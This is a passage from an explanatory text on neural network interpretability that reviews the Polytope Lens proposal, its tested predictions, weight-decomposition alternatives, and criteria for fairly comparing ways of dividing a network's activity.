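*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposed using regions of activation space as the units, instead of neurons, directions or latents. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the boundary between these states divides the space in two. Together, the later neurons divide it into a huge number of regions, called polytopes. Within one polytope, the rest of the network performs a single linear calculation plus a constant. A meaning would then belong to a group of neighbouring polytopes.

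The proposal came with three predictions. The first was that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have a single meaning. Nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did mostly share a meaning, but many directions found by a standard method also had a single meaning. The second was that boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, but the difference was small and appeared only in trained networks. The third was that scaling an activation vector changes the network's answer where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true, since many changes occurred far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. The researchers weren't sure that polytopes were worth the complexity, because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

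Some researchers divide the network's weights instead of its activations. They look for components that add up to the weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Each component would be a mechanism, such as one for recognising wheels, and contents would belong to the states it produces.

A fair comparison between such divisions would give each the same data and count everything it needs, including the length of its dictionary and the activity it leaves unexplained. Otherwise a dictionary with one latent for every input would look perfect. The better division should also predict cases it wasn't fitted to, such as new combinations, like the red triangle that a dictionary of coloured shapes could not rebuild, and interventions that mix parts of two inputs, like the one that separated the two interpretations of p. It should also recur when researchers change the starting weights of their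 tool, but the latents of many sparse autoencoders do not.

Some competing ways of dividing the activity may do equally well on all of these tests. Within one polytope, describing the network by directions or by polytopes yields the same account of what it does, so the choice matters only for activations that cross a boundary. For the cat-and-car neuron, "cat or car" and "cat, and also car" may do equally well for all activations.
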